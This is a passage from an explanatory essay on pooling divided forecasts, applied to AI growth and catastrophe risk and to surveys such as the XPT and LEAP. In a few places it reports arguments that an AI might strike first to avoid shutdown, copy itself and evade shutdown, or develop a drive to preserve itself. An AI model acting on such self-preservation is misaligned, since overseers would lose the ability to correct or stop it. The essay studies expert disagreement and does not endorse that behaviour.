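The *beta-transformed pool* applies the cumulative curve B of a beta distribution to the linear pool's cumulative curve F, giving B(F(x)). The beta's two parameters can shift probability towards the centre of the forecast or away from it. If both are 2, for example, B(u) = 3u² − 2u³. This transformation keeps the divided panel's peaks near 2 and 18, because it multiplies the pool's density by at most 1.5 at any point, which isn't enough to fill the almost empty gap between them. But it also cuts the probability of the transformed world from 30% to 22%, although the correction is meant to fix the forecast's width.

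Gneiting and Ranjan also discuss a *spread-adjusted pool*, which narrows or widens each member's curve around its own centre before mixing. This keeps the peaks at 2 and 20 and does not change the odds between them. Knüppel and Krüger's *centred pool* instead moves all the members' curves to a common mean before mixing them, which removes disagreement from the variance. The divided panel's combined forecast would then have a single peak at 7.4, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

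*Trimming* drops some forecasts before pooling the rest. Analysts can drop those with the lowest and highest means to reduce the influence of outliers. Dropping one forecast from each end of the divided panel changes the split between the camps from 70–30 to 75–25. Dropping two from each end makes it 83–17, and dropping three removes the high camp. Analysts can also trim from the middle. Keeping only the three lowest and three highest forecasts would give the camps equal weight. In Taylor and Meng's COVID tests, trimming the ends made the linear pool 2.8% more accurate on average, while trimming the middle made it 0.9% less accurate.

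Taylor and Meng's method falls between the linear pool and quantile averaging. On a chart of the members' cumulative curves, the linear pool averages vertically, at a fixed growth rate, and quantile averaging works horizontally, at a fixed probability. Taylor and Meng average along slanted lines, with an angle of 90 degrees giving the linear pool and 0 degrees giving quantile averaging. The analyst chooses the angle that would have scored best in the past.

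Taylor and Meng found that combining two bell curves whose means are three standard deviations apart produces two peaks only at angles above about 85 degrees. The divided panel's camps are much further apart, so its two peaks remain at smaller angles. On a chart whose growth axis is 30 points long, an angle of 70 degrees leaves two peaks but moves them closer together, to about 4 and 16. At 45 degrees only one peak remains. The result depends on the length of the axis, because stretching the chart changes the slope of the lines.

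Averaging at an angle was slightly more accurate than the linear pool in most of Taylor and Meng's tests. It improved the COVID forecasts by 0.8% on average and the electricity forecasts by 0.6%, and did especially well in the tails. These gains are small, and they come with the risk of losing a peak.

| Method | Can it keep the divided panel's two peaks? |
|---|---|
| Beta-transformed pool | Yes, but it can change the odds between them |
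| Spread-adjusted pool | Yes |
| Centred pool | No |
| Trimming the ends | Only if some of the minority remain |
| Averaging at an angle | Only at steep angles |

Most of these corrections have settings that analysts tune on past outcomes, and newer methods need even more data. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, note that a single beta curve can correct errors in a forecast's position and width but not more complicated errors, such as those with several peaks. *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) had already replaced the single curve with a mixture of beta curves. Wu and Griffin use a flexible curve made of many short pieces and update it as outcomes arrive. In simulations, it corrected errors that the beta curve couldn't. On exchange rates and US inflation, it generally improved calibration,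 but accuracy improved most where the original forecasts had been poorly calibrated.

Two other recent papers show how such methods rely on records of past outcomes. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the beta correction to forecasts of when an event will happen. Many AI forecasts take the same form, but meteorologists have plenty of past events from which to estimate the settings. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) combines five quantiles that one expert gave for the takings of film programmes at two cinemas, where the actual takings are known. No such record exists for whether advanced AI will transform the economy, so choosing the settings for a question like that in effect adds another opinion to the panel's.

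### How AI forecasters combine curves

Surveys of AI researchers have used both averages and medians. Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities, which gives a linear pool. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves with a median. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the researchers had planned to average probabilities but instead took the median of each of the two numbers that describe a fitted curve, partly because outliers affect this method less. They also ran the planned analysis as a check, and it gave different forecasts. Taking the two medians separately can also pair one person's value for the first number with another person's value for the second, producing a curve that matches nobody's answers.

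LEAP uses both methods. Its analysts mix the panellists' fitted curves into a linear pool, but its headline figures are usually medians of people's answers. The two can differ widely when a panel is split. On the divided panel, the median member's central forecast is 2 and the pool's median is 2.6, a small difference, but the median member's 90% quantile is 3.3 and the pool's is 21.7. A reader who sees only the median member's figures will conclude that fast growth is out of the question.

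The same limit applies to the headline result of the economists' survey, in which Karger and colleagues report a median growth forecast of 2.5% for every group. Up to half of a group could expect almost any higher rate without changing the median.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, combines forecasts from different methods as well as from different people. It uses three methods to estimate when AI will be able to take over coding at a leading AI company. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, another the revenue of AI companies, and the third the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model mixes the results, as in a linear pool. If one method pointed to 2027 and another to 2045, the mixture would have a peak near each date.

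In the group's 2026 update, however, Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same answer, and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident than the mixture. A linear pool can't add this confidence itself, because its variance is never smaller than the average variance of the forecasts in it, however well they agree. Whether agreement justifies a narrower forecast depends on how independent the methods are. The same person chose the settings for all three, so a small adjustment seems about right.

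### Choosing by purpose

The linear pool is the best choice for showing what a panel believes, or for making a plan that has to work under either outcome. It is probably somewhat too wide when the members' distributions differ only by a shift, but that is usually a smaller mistake than removing an outcome to which part of the panel gives a high probability.

For a quantity that people forecast repeatedly, such as next quarter's inflation, the analyst should choose a combining method based on past scores. Quantile averaging, the median, trimming and the corrected pools are all worth trying, and the analyst can keep whichever scores best on questions not used to tune it.

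The median suits a headline figure if it is labelled as the typical member's forecast. The logarithmic pool suits panels whose members have different evidence about the same world, and where one well-informed member's near-zero probability should pull the combined probability close to zero. Few AI panels are like this, because a near-zero probability often reflects the shape of someone's curve more than their knowledge of the tail.

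It isn't always clear whether forecasters differ by a shift or expect different scenarios. A simple check is to look for a range where the combined curve puts far more probability than any forecaster does. If the seven low forecasters expected 2% and the other three expected 3%, all with a standard deviation of 1, quantile averaging would centre on 2.3%, which everyone considers likely. On the divided panel, it puts 89% of the probability in a range to which no forecaster gives more than a 2.3% probability. When a method fails this check, the analyst should go back to the linear pool.

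## Reporting a divided panel and acting on it

Analysts face a similar choice between averages when a panel forecasts a single event. Suppose ten people estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Five say 0.4% and five say 40%.

### Three summaries of the same answers

The mean of the ten probabilities is 20.2%. This is the linear pool applied to a yes-or-no event.

The *geometric mean of odds* is the logarithmic pool for such an event. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 40% means odds of 0.667 and 0.4% means odds of about 0.004. The analyst multiplies the n people's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability:

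p / (1 − p) = [Π pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]^(1/n)

For this panel it gives 4.9%. Averaging everyone's log-odds comes to the same thing.

The median has no definite value here, because any number between 0.4% and 40% leaves five people on each side. By convention analysts take the midpoint, 20.2%, but the median jumps to one camp's answer if a single person changes sides:

| People saying 0.4% and 40% | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
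|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 16.2% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 and 5 | 20.2% | 4.9% | Anything from 0.4% to 40% |
| 4 and 6 | 24.2% | 7.9% | 40% |

### The case for the mean

Suppose a reader thinks that one camp understands the risk and the other doesn't, but can't tell which. The camps are then rival hypotheses, and the probability of a catastrophe is

P(low camp is right) × 0.4% + P(high camp is right) × 40%

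With equal trust in the two camps, that is 20.2%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is exactly right in such cases. In one example, a question about "Cambridge" could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, and a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and 80% of the other, its overall chance of being true is 55%.

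The weights in this formula are the reader's trust in each camp, which need not match the camp's share of the panel. A reader who gives the high camp only a 10% chance of being right should forecast 4.4%, even though half the panel is in that camp.

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds an argument from consistency. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event one third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. Rescaling would fix the total, but the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

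### Why some forecasters prefer the geometric mean

The mean barely changes when a very low forecast falls further. If the low camp said 0.004% instead of 0.4%, the mean would fall only from 20.2% to 20.0%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%. If the low camp has evidence that rules out most routes to catastrophe, the mean barely reflects it. But if the camps are rival hypotheses, the mean should change this little, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the high camp is right.

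Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, uses the geometric mean. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the group used it to combine eight people's estimates of the risk of dying in a nuclear strike on London within a month (Samotsvety, 2022). It followed a published recommendation, and chose this method over a newer version that it considered more likely to overfit past data and another that had been tested less.

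The London forecast also shows the method's weakness. The lowest estimate was about one in ten billion. The group reported a risk of 24 in a million after dropping the highest and lowest answers, but the result was 3.1 in a million with them included. Dropping one answer from each end wouldn't change the result for the panel that splits five to five.

Answers of exactly 0% are worse still, because a single one makes the geometric mean of odds zero, or undefined if someone else answers 100%. Adamczewski had this problem when he reanalysed the survey of AI researchers for AI Impacts. He tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones, but the result depended heavily on the limits he chose. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds was close to the plain mean. The same happens on the catastrophe panel, where raising the low camp's answers to 10% would give a geometric mean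 of 21.4%.

The geometric mean can be a sound choice. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who check on the same unfolding event at different times. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so the geometric mean is more accurate because it gives extreme answers more influence. But the simulated experts all interpret what they see correctly and differ only in when they look.

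In 2024 Samotsvety asked six forecasters whether AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. They answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group's combined figure was 9.7%, while the arithmetic mean of the answers was 17.3%. One forecaster wrote, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%", and suggested taking a geometric average of the two, which would give 2.2%. If the forecaster thinks each figure is equally likely to be right, the answer should be their arithmetic mean, 10.1%.

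The two averages differ little when forecasts are moderate. In simulations of rival hypotheses, Tammet and colleagues found that using the geometric mean instead of the mean worsened the base-2 log score by 0.002 bits. For the panel split between 0.4% and 40%, the expected loss would be 0.21 bits, about a hundred times as much.

A gap that large can change a decision. Tammet and colleagues use the standard rule of taking a precaution if the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost as a share of that loss. A safety measure that costs 10% of the damage it would prevent is worth buying if the probability of that damage is 20.2%, but not if it is 4.9%. If the two camps are equally likely to be right, the expected loss from wrongly going without the measure is twice the expected loss from wrongly buying it.

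### Extremising

Some analysts *extremise* the combined probability, or push it away from 50%, because averaging can waste evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed.

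If both forecasters saw the same flip, the combined probability should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, the odds double twice, from 1 to 4, and the combined probability should be 4/5. The analyst receives two answers of 2/3 in either case and can't tell which combined probability is right without knowing whether the forecasters saw the same flip.

The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor γ. When γ is 1, the result is the geometric mean of odds. Tammet and colleagues show that, for two forecasters who start from 50%, γ should be 2 if their evidence is entirely separate and 1 if it is identical. When half the evidence was shared, the best single value was 1.2, but no value gave the right answer every time.

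Extremising has a good record on ordinary forecasting questions. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes extremising a logarithmic pool as a state-of-the-art method and explains that the pool should be extremised more when forecasters' information overlaps less.

On the divided panel, however, a factor of 2 lowers the geometric mean from 4.9% to 0.27%, below every panelist's forecast. Treating all ten people as independent sources of evidence would require a factor of 10, which would give a probability of about one in seven trillion.

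Moving away from 50% is also wrong if the forecasters started somewhere else. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts with separate evidence both say 25%. If they started from 50%, both found evidence against the event and the combined probability should be 10%. If they started from 10%, both found evidence for it and the combined probability should be 50%. The corrected formula is

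x = x₀ + γ(x̄ − x₀)

where x̄ is the forecasters' average log-odds and x₀ the log-odds they started from. With a factor of 2, the catastrophe panel's combined probability is 0.27% for a starting point of 50% and 21% for a starting point of 1%.

Two camps that have read the same papers and heard each other's arguments have little separate evidence to add up. They disagree mainly because they start from different places and interpret the evidence differently, so there is no agreed x₀ to put in the formula. Satopää and colleagues assume that all the forecasters share one model of the world and differ only in what they know, which isn't true of such a panel.

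*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) recommends averaging for forecasters who work closely together and methods that produce more extreme combined forecasts for those who study separate sources. If members of the same camp have separate evidence, an analyst could extremise within each camp and then take the mean of the two results.

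### What to publish

A report on a divided panel should include:

- **Every individual answer.** Samotsvety lists them beside the forecasters' comments. A large survey can use a chart with one dot per person.
- **The share of people in each camp.** The report should say where it draws the line and why. If the answers have no clear gap, it shouldn't describe camps at all.
- **Both peaks and their weights.** It helps to show how the combined forecast changes with other weights.
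- **Within-forecaster uncertainty and between-forecaster disagreement, separately.**

For the growth panel of seven and three, the summary could read:

> Seven of ten forecasters expect growth of 0% to 4% a year and consider much faster growth almost impossible. The other three expect 12% to 28%. Weighting everyone equally gives a 70% chance of ordinary growth and a 30% chance of transformation, with less than a 1% chance of growth between 5% and 12%. Disagreement between forecasters accounts for 93% of the variance in the combined forecast.

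The unanimous panel has the same combined curve but needs a different summary:

> All ten forecasters agree that there is a 70% chance that growth will be about 2% a year and a 30% chance that it will be about 20%.

The variance split is less useful for a yes-or-no event. On the catastrophe panel, disagreement accounts for only 24% of the variance, although one camp's probability is a hundred times the other's. The rest is within-forecaster uncertainty, nearly all of it in the high camp, whose members are unsure whether the catastrophe will happen. The individual answers show the dispute much better than the variance split does.

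For forecasts of dates, Adamczewski advises giving at least two points on the curve, not just the median year. His suggested one-sentence summary of the 2023 survey gave the years by which the combined forecast puts the chance of full automation at 20% (2048) and 80%. A longer version added that the middle half of experts put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%. He also warns readers not to mistake the 95% confidence band in earlier charts for the range of opinion. That band shows how precisely the survey measured the average. It is far narrower than a band containing 95% of respondents' curves, which would cover almost the entire chart.

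When several results appear side by side, people may repeat only some of them. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven reported a date for full automation. Six gave only the earlier forecast, for all tasks, and none gave only the later one, for all occupations. He therefore prefers a single headline that merges the two questions. For a divided panel, the equivalent is a headline that gives both camps' forecasts.

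Reporting two quantiles can still mislead readers when a forecast has two peaks. The growth forecaster's 20% and 80% quantiles are 1.4% and 18.3%. A reader who saw only those figures would probably think growth of 8% or 10% was quite likely.

Ord explains in his Forethought essay why giving a single year is especially misleading. If an expert's median is four years away, most people will hear "between three and five years", even if the expert gives a 10% chance to the next year and another 10% to more than 25 years away. Many will treat the named year as a deadline and dismiss the forecaster when it passes. People with similar forecasts can also seem to disagree if one stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years and another stresses that it will probably take longer.

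Ord instead splits the forecast into periods that matter to the audience. He reads Kokotajlo's forecast as giving 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later terms. A policymaker can easily see that planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore 65% of the probability.

### One decision and three plans

Suppose a government must decide now how to support people who lose their jobs over the decade, and it accepts the growth forecaster's odds of 70% and 30%. Short retraining courses are enough in the ordinary world, but in the transformed world AI does almost all paid work, so people need an income that doesn't depend on having a job.

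An official who plans for the mean growth rate of 7.4% would prepare for an economy that changes quickly but still has plenty of jobs, and would pay for long retraining courses. Those are more than people need in the ordinary world and little help in the transformed one. The losses, in billions of dollars compared with the best plan for each world, might be:

| Plan | Ordinary world | Transformed world | Expected loss |
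|---|---|---|---|
| Short courses, for ordinary growth | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Universal income, for transformation | 50 | 0 | 35 |
| Long courses, for the mean | 30 | 90 | 48 |

The plan for the mean is never the best of the three, and it is the worst whenever the chance of transformation is between 18% and 75%. Of the other two, short courses are better if that chance is below one third and universal income is better if it is above, so raising the estimate from 30% to 35% would change the decision.

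The mean is the right input when costs or benefits are proportional to the outcome. Suppose the government sells a bond that will pay investors $1 billion for each percentage point of average growth. The expected payment is $7.4 billion, though the actual payment will almost certainly be far from that. If the government priced the bond at the median of 2.6, it would sell it for about a third of its expected value, assuming a dollar is worth the same in both worlds. However, the government shouldn't use the mean to decide how much to keep in reserve, because it would owe about $20 billion in the transformed world.

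The government could also hedge by spending $5 billion to pass the laws and build the payment system for a universal income, but keep offering short courses until the economy started to transform. Suppose the slow start would cost another $20 billion if the economy did transform. The total loss would be $5 billion in the ordinary world and $25 billion in the transformed one, for an expected loss of $11 billion (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25).

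This hedge beats all three plans whenever the chance of transformation is between about 6% and 64%, because it covers both likely worlds, while the long courses suit a world that nobody expects. It could also appeal to a divided panel. People sure of the ordinary world would prefer short courses and people sure of transformation would prefer universal income, but both would rank the hedge second.

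Hedging works only if the government has enough warning. If the economy changed so fast that the government still lost $95 billion in the transformed world, the expected loss from hedging would be $32 billion, slightly more than from offering only short courses.

### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord applies similar reasoning to the arrival of transformative AI. He warns that uncertainty about the date doesn't justify picking a convenient one, or waiting until the date becomes clear, because by then it will be too late for most useful preparations. He wants governments, academics and civil society to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it.

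Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may instead be neglecting the possibility that transformative AI arrives late. If it comes in 2035, the leading companies, the main AI techniques and the balance of power between countries may all be different. Plans that depend on today's details could then be useless, while slow projects such as founding a research field or training students would have had time to pay off. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of being too late.

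There are good arguments for giving short-horizon work priority anyway. Fewer people work on AI risk now than probably will later, as Ord acknowledges, so each person's contribution counts for more now. Useful work is easier to design for a world that resembles today's. Early arrival may also be more dangerous. Work aimed at it may remain useful if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year project can't help if AI comes in three years.

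The choice between a quick project and a slow one depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose the slow project takes five years and is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. If the quick project is equally valuable either way, the slow one must be worth 1.25 times as much when finished in time to break even on Ord's odds, or twice as much if there is an even chance of arrival within five years. If the quick project is worth three times as much when AI arrives early, the slow one must be worth 1.75 or four times the quick project's value when AI arrives late.

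Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so some slow projects would pass even the hardest of these tests. One person usually has to choose between the two kinds of work, but a funder or a field can support both. If it accepts Ord's odds, it should support a substantial amount of slow work. A funder who expects AI much sooner should fund slow projects only if their payoffs are exceptionally large.

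## What tournaments and expert panels have found about AI risk

The invented panel had five people at 0.4% and five at 40%. Real forecasters of AI risk often disagree by more than this factor of 100, but their answers mostly spread across a wide range instead of clustering at two values.

### The tournament of 2022

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included AI researchers, people with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think-tank generalists who study threats to humanity. Participants revised their forecasts over four stages, working in teams that debated the questions and wrote up the main reasons for high and low answers. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive reasoning and used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions.

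Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives each group's median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
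| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Experts and superforecasters disagree more about the distant future than the near future in percentage points, but less as a ratio. The experts' median probability of extinction is 0.02 percentage points above the superforecasters' for 2030 and 2.6 points above it for 2100, while the ratio between the medians falls from 200 to eight.

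Participants who gave low forecasts argued that killing everyone would be very hard, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by reaching them, and humans would defend themselves. Those with high forecasts replied that an AI could use many methods, such as engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and would need to succeed only once. They added that it might strike first to avoid being shut down.

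Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. This reduced the experts' median from nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

The two groups agreed much more about priorities. Hadshar reports that both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only once, when they divided $50 billion at the end of the tournament on the assumption that nobody was yet spending anything on these threats.

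Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some of them later blamed the format in comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They said that feedback in the written threads could take more than a week and that teams were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

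Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. But someone who sincerely thinks the danger will come with much more powerful AI would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100.

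### One long tail

On an ordinary probability axis, the superforecasters' answers about extinction by 2100 cluster near zero, with a long tail to the right. Half are below 0.38%. A logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, shows how much the answers near zero differ. The highest answer is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer.

All but two of the AI experts' answers are spread fairly evenly on the logarithmic axis, from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The other two are far lower. This looks like one wide range of opinion rather than two camps. But with only 29 experts, a modest dip in the middle could easily go unnoticed.

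Plotting the superforecasters' and AI experts' answers together is unlikely to produce two peaks either. The groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, so two equally wide bell curves on a logarithmic axis would show separate peaks only if each had a standard deviation smaller than a factor of about 2.8. Answers within each group commonly differ by a factor of ten or more. The groups do differ, but knowing that someone is a superforecaster doesn't help much in predicting their answer.

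Some superforecasters answered exactly 0%, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. If an analyst plots those answers at one in a quadrillion instead, they form a separate cluster at the far left of the chart. This cluster can look like a group with a shared view, but some of the people in it may believe that extinction is impossible, while others may have rounded down.

The answer format can also greatly change estimates of very small probabilities. The organisers asked members of the public how likely human extinction from any cause was by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the effect would be weaker among experts, who had mostly considered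 the question before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could change an answer tenfold.

### A panel chosen to disagree

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

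An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. Their forecasts for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly moved:

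| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

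This panel has two clusters because Rosenberg and colleagues recruited from both ends of opinion and left out the middle, so the study can't show that opinion at large is split. Even so, the highest sceptic finished at 2% and the lowest concerned participant at 2.4%, leaving almost no gap between the groups. The average of all 22 final answers, about 12%, depends on the two groups being equal in size. With 16 sceptics and 6 concerned participants, and each group's average unchanged, it would have been about 7%.

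The disagreement extended to catastrophes that some people could survive. The median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%.

#### What would change their minds

The researchers asked both groups to find *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for several more years without one.

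Yet for a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Cruxes like this are hard to find for a mathematical reason. Forecasters should expect their probabilities, on average, to stay the same. If both sides give the event in a short-run question the same chance, the average gap they expect after learning the answer equals today's gap, unless one of the answers would leave the lower forecaster with the higher probability. They can therefore expect the question to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

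Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20%, gives some event a 50% chance, and would move to 30% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12%, gives the event a 10% chance, and would move to 1% if it happened and 0.02% if it didn't. An observer who gives the event a 30% chance would expect the gap between their risk estimates to shrink from 19.9 points to 15.7. If all three had given the event a 50% chance, and the sceptic had still started from 0.12%, the expected gap would have stayed at 19.9 points.

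In the XPT, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so few of these could help show which group was right. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment research, while the sceptics would learn most from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds.

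#### The next thousand years

The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median forecast was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

The concerned group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics a 90% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of the dispute about this century may therefore be about speed. The comparison can't show how much, because both the period and the outcomes in the question changed. Some sceptics may have been thinking of a miserable future in which humanity survives.

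### Field's two outlooks

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for divisions of opinion in a broader group. He emailed 1,090 people who worked on machine learning, most of whom had papers at a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

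Field concludes that the experts hold one of two outlooks. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

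The evidence for the outlooks is that these beliefs are correlated, but that doesn't establish that there are two groups of people. The same correlations would appear if people were spread along a single scale from "tool" to "agent", with most near the centre. Opinions about taxes and public spending, for example, are correlated even though many voters are in the middle.

The spread of the answers gives a rough check on whether the experts split into opposing groups. The standard deviation would be 2 if half had answered 1 and half 5, and 1.4 if they had used all five answers equally. For Field's nine statements it runs from 1.0 to 1.3, which rules out an even split between the extremes but not a milder one. A panel divided equally between 2 ("disagree") and 4 ("agree") would have a standard deviation of 1.

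About 77% of respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time. But only about 10% of the people surveyed responded, and those already interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so.

### Larger panels in 2025 and 2026

LEAP is a better guide to mainstream expert opinion, because its organisers sought out prominent people. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. On questions where the experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation was within forecasters and 51% between them. Those questions came from the first three surveys and covered topics such as AI's use of electricity, so the even split may not hold for questions about catastrophes.

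LEAP turned to catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
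| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's announcement gives no quartiles for these forecasts, so it is unclear how much the experts disagreed, but the written reasons show that they did. Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything so deadly could happen.

LEAP defines catastrophe as the XPT did. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the risks under the other two scenarios, a typical LEAP expert's overall probability of catastrophe by 2100 is probably between 2% and 10%. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% in 2022. The difference may reflect how the experts were recruited rather than a decline in concern. The XPT's experts had volunteered for months of debate about existential risk, whereas LEAP recruited people for their standing in their fields.

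Superforecasters sometimes give higher probabilities than experts. LEAP also asked whether, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

People who work on preventing catastrophe give the highest figures. At the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people in this field, the median estimate among 59 respondents was a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100, though their answers differed by a factor of at least a hundred. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to make a career of reducing it, so one would expect this group's median to be high whatever the true risk.

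Another recent survey used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which a panel answers in rounds and sees a summary of the group's views between rounds. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

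A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so these figures can't be compared with those from the XPT or LEAP. They also can't be added up. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all came from the same few events.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also reports experts' estimates for a future with practical safety measures. The experts put five risks above 10% in that future: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. All 24 risks stayed above 5%. A Delphi study is poorly suited to showing whether experts split into two camps, because seeing the group's answer between rounds can draw participants towards it.

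### How accurate the forecasts have been

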